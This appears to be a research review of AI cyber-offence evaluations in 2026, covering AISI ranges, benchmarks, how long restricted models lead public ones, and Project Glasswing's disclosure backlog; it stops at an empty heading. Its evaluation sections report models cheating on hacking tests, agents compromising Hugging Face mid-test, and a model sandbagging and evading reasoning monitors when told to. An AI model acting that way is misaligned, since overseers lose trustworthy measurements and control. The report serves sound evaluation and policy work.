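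*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, but with no network login. Its one objective was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

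| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from November 10 to 13 and used a pre-release version. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), but the median run is a better guide to what an attack would cost. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the useful comparison for the five-hour time would be with human attackers. Some coverage instead compared it with the five months AISI needed to build the range, which Thesis9 notes is a comparison between passing a test and building it.

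Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would break into this network at least 78% of the time. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. Several conditions also made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results don't describe what the public versions would agree to do.
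- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding.
- AISI had turned off one group of Windows defences because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, without first breaking into the outer ones.

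The lack of defenders in Zero Energy may matter most. On Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, even though Astra was better at almost everything else. A real security team might therefore have caught Astra, although some runs were quick enough to finish overnight. Zero Energy doesn't show whether a team would have caught it.

The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services. This could have helped or hindered the models, since a small network has fewer ways in but is easier to search.

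AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. The setup mistake weakens this conclusion a little, since the Critical level requires such an attack to be "end-to-end" and the models skipped part of the break-in. AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately in the next version of the range.

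### Why a score can be too low

Testers can easily underestimate a model by stopping too early. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of *n* runs finds it is 1 − 0.999^*n*, or about 1% for 10 runs, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD with Mythos Preview took about 1,000 runs. A tester who stopped after 10 would probably have concluded that the model could not find the 27-year-old flaw.

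Each run also has to be long enough. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit at that level would have made about half of the successful runs fail. In a separate study, AISI found that raising token limits changed how capable models appeared and how fast the best ones seemed to be improving. AISI also thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

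A weak harness, the program that gives a model its tools, runs its commands and returns the results, can have a similar effect. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that when the US contractor tested the models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". A poor harness can therefore make public models look safer than they are and make a restricted model look further ahead of them than it is.

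Refusals can also lower a score, because a model may decline a task it could have done. On one biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 63%, or 90% counting every refusal as correct. Its true ability lies somewhere between the two. AISI avoided much of this uncertainty on Zero Energy by switching the safeguards off.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading the reasoning it writes while it works. Astra could sandbag without being caught when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. It was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it sandbags without being told to.

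Sandbagging could hardly have changed Astra's cyber rating, because the model did well enough to get the highest rating anyway. It is a bigger problem when a developer rates a model below a threshold, because the developer is then relying on the model's failures being genuine. AISI has tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Developers can also train a copy of the model on a few correct solutions and check whether its scores rise more than that small amount of training should explain.

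### Why a score can be too high

Models often cheat on these tests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three different sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of attempts on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, leaving an honest success rate of 26.1%. Models cheated by looking up published solutions online or reading the answers in the test's own files. Earlier audits of similar tests found far less cheating, in one case in only 0.3% of the records.

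The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some models then searched the internet less but probed the test's own systems more. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Testers can cut off the internet, as AISI did for Zero Energy, but they still have to read the records of successful runs to see how the model succeeded.

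A model that cheats by breaking into the testing system to get its answer may be showing the ability that the developer is worried about, as OpenAI's agents did when they compromised Hugging Face during a test. A developer should count such a run as a failure on the task, but also as evidence of what the model can do and is willing to do.

Testers also can't use a benchmark to tell which model could break into a harder network once models get nearly everything right. Sol already succeeded in 94% of Irregular's simpler network attack tests, so Astra's 100% showed little about how much better it was. Zero Energy reached this point the first time AISI used it. Testers can still compare time and cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about two and a half times cheaper than GPT-6 Astra.

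### What would show that public models fall short?

A developer could run all of these tests well and still not know whether its model finds flaws that public models miss. To find out, it would need to compare the restricted model with the best public ones on the same tasks, with the same tools and budget. Anthropic's OpenBSD search did not include such a comparison.

FrontierCyber comes fairly close to this. Irregular ran Astra and Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, on the same version of the test. Astra solved 52 more challenges in total, so it solved at least 52 that Sol did not, and more if Sol solved any that Astra missed. However, Irregular doesn't report what budget each model had, and the comparison leaves out open-weight models and models from other companies. AISI has so far tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, although it expects to add others.

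"The same budget" could mean the same number of tokens or the same amount of money, and the choice can change which model looks better. Suppose a run of a public model costs $10 and has a 0.1% chance of finding a certain flaw, while a run of a restricted model costs $100 and has a 0.8% chance. For $10,000, a tester can run the public model 1,000 times, with a 63% chance of finding the flaw, or the restricted model 100 times, with a 55% chance. The public model is more likely to find the flaw for the same money, even though the restricted model is eight times as likely to find it in a single run. Equal spending is probably the better rule for estimating uplift because attackers pay in money, though an attacker in a hurry may care more about time.

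The targets also have to be new to both models, which rules out flaws that were public before either model's training data ended. Testers should include some repaired code to check for false alarms, as Fort did with FreeBSD. They also have to decide whether to test with safeguards on or off. Testing a public model with its safeguards off measures what it could do for someone who gets past them, which may be more than an ordinary attacker could get from it. Sol failed on Zero Energy even with its safeguards off.

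Such a comparison can be inexpensive. At the median price, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000. The harder parts are getting access to every restricted model and continuing to build targets that the best models have not already beaten.

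## How far ahead are restricted models, and for how long?

Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of every publicly available model when Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026. A public model matched it on some tests about three weeks later. Its lead in writing exploits lasted longer, perhaps three months. The first open-weight model that British testers ranked with the Mythos family became available about seven months after the announcement.

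### The lead in April

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had solved before April 2025.

AISI also tested models on a cyber range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts without any passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

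Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the range barely tested its skill with industrial equipment. The model was still improving when AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens.

### GPT-5.5 draws level

On April 30, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use. It finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, which is within the margin of error. Two older public models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 52.4% and 48.6%. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

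Reports give Mythos Preview both 73% and 68.6% on expert tasks, and it isn't clear why the figures differ. A newer model version probably doesn't explain the gap, because AISI reported on one only after the GPT-5.5 results, and that version did better. The tasks may have changed, since AISI's suite went from 95 tasks in the GPT-5.5 comparison to 96 by July.

Chance could also explain the difference between 68.6% and 73%. All four percentages in the GPT-5.5 comparison are consistent with 21 expert tasks attempted five times each. If so, 68.6% is 72 successes out of 105 attempts and 73% is about 77, and rerunning the same tasks could easily change the total by five. The 68.6% figure is better to compare with GPT-5.5's score because both come from the same exercise.

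### Two versions of Mythos Preview

AISI first tested an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through development, but Project Glasswing partners received a stronger one. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer checkpoint is better at this test, because two equally good models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no other model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

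Epoch AI thinks this mix-up explains much of the disagreement about Mythos Preview. People who called it level with GPT-5.5 were often right about the early checkpoint. For instance, Schneier (2026) relied on AISI's comparison in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. AISI's tests don't fully support that title, because they used practice targets and simulated networks with flaws for the models to find, and didn't measure how many unknown flaws each model could find in real software.

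### A longer lead in writing exploits

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap on ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 component, along with the patch for each. A model can earn up to 16 points per flaw, for steps that range from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the percentage of points each model earned and its success on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag problems.

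| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | 57.2% | 40.7% | 38.1% | 21.4% |
| CTF-Archive | 65.6% | 70.5% | 48.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag problems but far behind on exploits, so whether a model is "as good as Mythos" depends on the skill. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on May 28, seven weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, and it was still 19 points behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. CAISI switched off the separate systems that block harmful requests to the American models, so the scores show what the models could do. Ordinary users of the public models would have got less help.

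The gap is widest for complete exploits. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Mythos Preview was able to run its own code through 21 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 through two. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that GPT-5.5 needed a proprietary harness for both. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is smaller on *ExploitGym*, a broader benchmark of 898 real flaws. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of them, GPT-5.5 for 120 and Opus 4.6 for 15.

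OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which became public in July, seems to have closed most of the gap. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* reports OpenAI's own ExploitBench results, in which Sol scores 73.5%, Mythos Preview 74.2% and the newer Mythos 5 78%. These scores can't be compared directly with CAISI's, because Mythos Preview scores only 57.2% in CAISI's set-up.

In OpenAI's table, Mythos Preview's lead had almost disappeared after about three months. The lead may actually have lasted longer, because published solutions may have raised scores on this benchmark, and Sol scored only about 12% on the 20 newer flaws. Without a Mythos Preview score on those flaws, nobody can tell whether Sol had really caught up.

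### What Epoch AI concluded

Epoch AI's June 2026 review combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, but its lead over GPT-5.5 was nearer four months of ordinary progress, because GPT-5.5 was also above the trend. A rival that stayed three months ahead of the trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level in early August, which roughly fits Sol's result in July. The intervals are wide, so the lead could have been much shorter or longer.

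pointestimate, in *How good is Mythos?*, takes a more sceptical view. On a Microsoft benchmark, Mythos Preview scored almost exactly what the earlier trend predicted, and on CyberGym it was only slightly ahead. But the Microsoft benchmark tests defence, by asking models to write rules that detect attacks, and the result came from the early checkpoint. Epoch AI considers CyberGym too nearly solved to separate the best models. The harder exploit benchmarks leave more room at the top, and there the lead is large.

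Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was ahead at finding flaws. It counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model, and older models with the same budget might also have found many more flaws.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a private Anthropic test that requires a model to find flaws in open-source software and at least crash the program. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 61.5%. This suggests that Mythos Preview has a real advantage in finding flaws, though a modest one compared with the jump from two complete V8 exploits to 21.

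### Did smaller models find the same flaws?

Several people have tried to reproduce Mythos Preview's published findings with cheaper models. They gave the models very different amounts of code, which matters because choosing where to look is a large part of finding a flaw.

| Attempt | Models | Code given to the models | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fort | Eight small or cheap models | The relevant function only | All eight noticed the FreeBSD flaw, but few understood the OpenBSD one |
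| Vidoc Security | GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 | The relevant file | Both found the FreeBSD flaw, and Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD one |
| AISLE, known flaw | Six small or mid-priced models | The relevant file | Each found the FreeBSD flaw in one to three of three runs |
| AISLE, new flaws | GPT-5.4-nano | The whole FreeBSD kernel | Several real bugs among hundreds of reports |
| clearbluejar | Two open-weight models | About 50 files | Both missed the FreeBSD flaw at first, then found it in most repeat tests |

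Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a fairly generous test of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The testers chose the file, the model divided it into sections, and a separate copy of the model examined each section. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in the encryption library Botan in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw every time, but GPT-5.4 never did. Neither fully reproduced the flaws in FFmpeg or in wolfSSL, another encryption library. Vidoc Security, which sells a competing security product, did not try to reproduce Mythos Preview's full attacks.

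Scanning one file cost less than $30. The FreeBSD kernel has roughly 35,000 files, so scanning them all the same way could cost up to about $1 million. A sensible search would start with the most promising files and cost far less, but a test on one file known to contain the flaw doesn't show what it would cost to find the flaw without knowing where it was.

AISLE used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, to search the whole FreeBSD kernel in ten hours. All of AISLE's tests that weekend cost under $100. The scan produced hundreds of reports, and AISLE checked the 30 to 40 that looked most promising. Some were real, including a memory flaw that seems to be about 26 years old. FreeBSD had not yet decided how serious that flaw was. This is good evidence that a cheap model can find new flaws without being told where to look. However, AISLE's repeated detections of the FreeBSD flaw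 that Mythos Preview had found came from scans of the one file that contained it.

AISLE argues that this makes no difference, because its tool examines every file separately and would treat that file the same way in a full scan. This holds for noticing the flaw, but a larger scan also produces more false alarms for people to check. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's tool on about 50 files with two open-weight models. In the first run, Gemma 4 31B dismissed the flaw, citing a safety check that wasn't in the code, but it found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of that file. The other model, GPT-OSS-20b, noticed the flaw, but the tool dropped it after the model gave conflicting verdicts.

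The false alarms were harder to get rid of. clearbluejar read all 30 reports from Gemma's first run. Only one described a real defect, and it was a different one. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw cut the list to five. So a better harness can replace some of a stronger model's judgement, though a person still has to check the remaining reports.

The published attempts suggest that Mythos Preview had little advantage in recognising many of these flaws once a model was analysing the right code. They provide less evidence about its advantage in a full search, and almost none about exploits. The APNIC researcher's new zero-days are perhaps the best evidence that public models can carry out the whole search, but nobody has compared those models with Mythos Preview on equal budgets.

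### How fast the models improve

AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens, succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a security expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, AISI's estimate was 4.7 months, which would multiply it by about 5.9 in a year. The research non-profit METR estimates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of separate research, gives 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024.

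Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above AISI's trend, but AISI could not tell by how much. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Experts had timed only a few of those six, so the estimates at the top of the scale are uncertain. It was also too early to tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

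### When can anyone download it?

Because developers can't monitor or block what people do with a downloaded model, the open-weight lag measures a different deadline for defenders.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks four months after Opus 4.6 was released. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them.

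With task length doubling every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability, because models improve more each month when progress is faster.

The size of the lead also depends on how it is measured. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to make open-weight by July 27. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview first did. But it averaged 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6's 16 and far below the 28.5 that the best American models had reached by then. It also failed to write a complete exploit for any of the 41 V8 flaws, while the strongest models managed about 20. Judged by averages rather than its one success,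 Kimi K3 was nearly six months behind.

Later estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index to estimate that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Z.ai had withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

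In July, AISI could not say whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made, but by December they had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model could finish AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

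Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to 12 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached that level at the early end of that range, at least for attacks on simulated networks. By then the strongest models had moved ahead again. AISI found that both of OpenAI's Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the public GPT-5.6 Sol never did. So even when public models catch up with one restricted model, they may still be behind a newer one.

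### Is distillation closing the gap?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It could shorten a lead by letting the trailing developer learn from the leader's answers instead of working everything out again. American officials suspect that Chinese companies do this without permission. However, a White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 said that such copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks.

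*Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* disputes this, citing GLM 5.1, an earlier Z.ai model that its developer allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6. GLM 5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 on a private test of rediscovering and exploiting real vulnerabilities. If the allegation is true, a distilled model can do more than look good on public benchmarks. But one private test is weak evidence, and a distilled model that outperforms the original has probably also learned from something else.

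Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AISI thinks much of the recent progress comes from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which many developers are pursuing at once.

Distillation can hardly explain why GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview. OpenAI had its model ready within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview's outputs before then. Whether rivals will match later models mainly through distillation is an open question, and the answer affects how useful restrictions are. Restricting a model slows rivals that rely on distillation, because they can't collect enough of its outputs, but it does little to extend the lead over rivals that catch up through their own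 research.

### How much is a head start worth?

Suppose defenders get a model *L* weeks before attackers get a similar one. A software maker needs *F* weeks to fix a flaw, and an organisation needs *I* weeks to install the fix. The organisation is protected in time only if defenders find the flaw by week *L* − *F* − *I*. If *F* + *I* is greater than *L*, the organisation will install the fix too late even if defenders find the flaw on the first day.

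Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, notes that researchers often give a software maker 90 days to prepare a fix. When attackers are already using a flaw, it goes without a patch for a median of nine days after someone detects the attack. Installing the patch takes a median of 43 more days, according to Verizon. The total is therefore about 52 days (7.4 weeks) for a flaw already under attack and 133 days (19 weeks) when the maker takes the full 90 days.

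| Lead | Roughly corresponds to | Flaws protected in time, fast case | Flaws protected in time, slow case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 weeks | GPT-5.5 on AISI's expert tasks | None | None |
| 13 weeks | GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench | Those found in the first 5.6 weeks (43%) | None |
| 30 weeks | Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's new ranges | Those found in the first 22.6 weeks (75%) | Those found in the first 11 weeks (37%) |

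The percentages assume defenders find flaws at a steady rate throughout the lead. They also describe the median organisation, so half of all organisations would still be exposed when the lead ends. A late fix still helps because it shortens the time attackers have.

The head start was slightly longer than the table shows, because many Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. If that added four weeks, the shortest lead would be seven weeks, just under the 7.4 weeks (52 days) needed in the fast case. Installing fixes takes 43 of those 52 days. If organisations installed fixes in two weeks instead, the fast case would take 23 days, and a seven-week lead would protect them from the flaws that defenders found in roughly the first half of that lead.

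## What happened when only chosen partners had access?

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to use its lead to give defenders a head start. By late May 2026, the company and its partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. People had to check and repair them, which was much slower. The partners have published far more security flaws than before, but there is little evidence so far that attackers have fewer to use.

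### Who got access, and on what terms

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic named 12 launch partners, including itself. The others were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. The partners were to use the model defensively, by searching their own and open-source code for flaws and staging attacks on their own systems.

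Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in usage credits. Once they had used the credits, partners would pay $25 per million tokens that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million to the open-source security projects Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The donations could also fund people's work, but most of the support was credits for the model's work, which turned out to be the easier part of the job.

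Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, because it had no reliable way to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. In May, Anthropic wrote that no AI company had strong enough safeguards for such a model. It hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had developed the safeguards.

On June 2, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. For most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Before getting access, each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement doesn't specify.

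*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US export order in June shut down other versions of Mythos. Some early testers, including Cisco, kept Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing members into its expanded Cyber Verification Program.

### From 38,000 candidates to 629 patches

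The 10,000 are flaws that Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners considered high- or critical-severity. Most partners had each found hundreds, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 10,000 the partners had confirmed or fixed.

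Anthropic's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, a separate effort, is better documented. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard, which also counts flaws found by its other models. Each finding starts as a candidate, a possible flaw flagged by a model. An outside security firm may then check it before it goes to the project's maintainers, the people who look after the software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May totals for reports and patches, which can be compared with November's.

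| Stage | High or critical severity, May 22 | All severities, May 22 | All severities, November 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found (candidates) | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
| Validated as real | 1,587 | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

Mythos Preview had rated every finding in the first column as high- or critical-severity. In May, 91% of those reviewed were real, but reviewers confirmed only 62% as high- or critical-severity. If the unreviewed findings were similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 candidates were real flaws of that severity.

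By November, 94% of reviewed findings counted as valid, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that valid findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Reviewers had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, so the 94% is weak evidence about the rest.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for this. Only the other 1,862 had gone through outside review, although reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings. Duplicates may explain some of the difference, but Anthropic says it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

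### A dispute over the number of fixes

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a "staggering failure" because it counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) presents the 217 fixes as the result of the whole project.

In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked the figures against Anthropic's dashboard. The 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The 629 figure is the better measure of repairs. Both figures leave out what Microsoft, Cisco and other partners fixed in their own products, so they don't show how well Glasswing worked overall.

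VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, also points to a sharp rise in duplicates. Garrity (2026) counted two in September in an earlier VulnCheck post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and by November there were more than 1,650. The rise mostly reflects double counting, because Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same as another of its own. VulnCheck instead thinks other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting.

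VulnCheck also argues that the flaws were not very dangerous, because attackers had used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because attackers use only roughly 0.9% of all published vulnerabilities within two months. At that rate, they would use about four of the 442 on average, and two or fewer nearly a quarter of the time by chance. The low number could also mean that defenders had found the flaws before attackers did.

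### Why people became the bottleneck

By November 2, maintainers had patched only 629 of the reported flaws, or 12%. From May 22 to that date, Anthropic's count of reported flaws rose by about 149 a week, and its count of patches by about 23. The number of flaws without a known patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers would need nearly four years to fix them all at 23 a week. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are false alarms and Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

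A model can search many programs at once, but someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a clear report. A maintainer then has to design a patch that doesn't break anything else. Patching a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average. The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each, so a volunteer who fixed them one at a time at that speed would need about 15 weeks. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

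Maintainers seem to have patched the most serious flaws first. As of May, they had patched 14% of the high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported, but only 2% of the others. The remaining flaws may therefore be less dangerous on average, though hundreds of serious ones were still unpatched.

Companies can patch their own code faster than open-source projects can. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a widely available model. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. For ordinary flaws, having staff to fix them may matter more than having the best model to find them.

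Sending reports without checking them is faster for Anthropic but gives maintainers more work. The curl project had published 34 reports from Anthropic's newer open-source scanner. It decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six low-severity and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen runs a small service of the same kind that checks every finding before reporting it and includes evidence. Projects have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The service works with only 15 projects, so the result might not hold at Anthropic's scale, but it supports the idea that careful reports are easier to act on.

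Anthropic put more money into repairs in August, when *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. According to The Next Web (2026), the money comes as credits for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating repairs and redesigning software to rule out whole types of attack. Credits can help maintainers write patches, but they don't directly pay for volunteers' time.

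### The reported unauthorised access

In April, Bloomberg reported that a few people in a private Discord group had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group figured out where the model was hosted with the help of information from an earlier leak at another company. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

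Hawley reports in *Anthropic's Most Dangerous AI Reportedly Accessed by Unauthorized Group Days After Launch* that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. This is fairly good evidence that the group had access, but only its own account supports the claim that it meant no harm. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and had found no evidence that its own systems were affected. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* adds that, according to a spokesperson, the incident did not spread beyond the contractor. At that point, Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had cut off the group's access.

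The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes the incident as a warning about relying on contractors' systems to restrict a model. The risk also grows with the number of people who have access. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, thought that thousands of employees at the partner organisations probably had it. If 5,000 people had access and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be about 39%.

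Lindner also thought that if a Discord group could get the model, China must already have it, but offered no evidence. When Anthropic expanded the project in June, it required new members to meet its security standards. Anthropic didn't mention the incident in the announcement, so the requirement may not have been a response to it.

### How Mosk measured the effect

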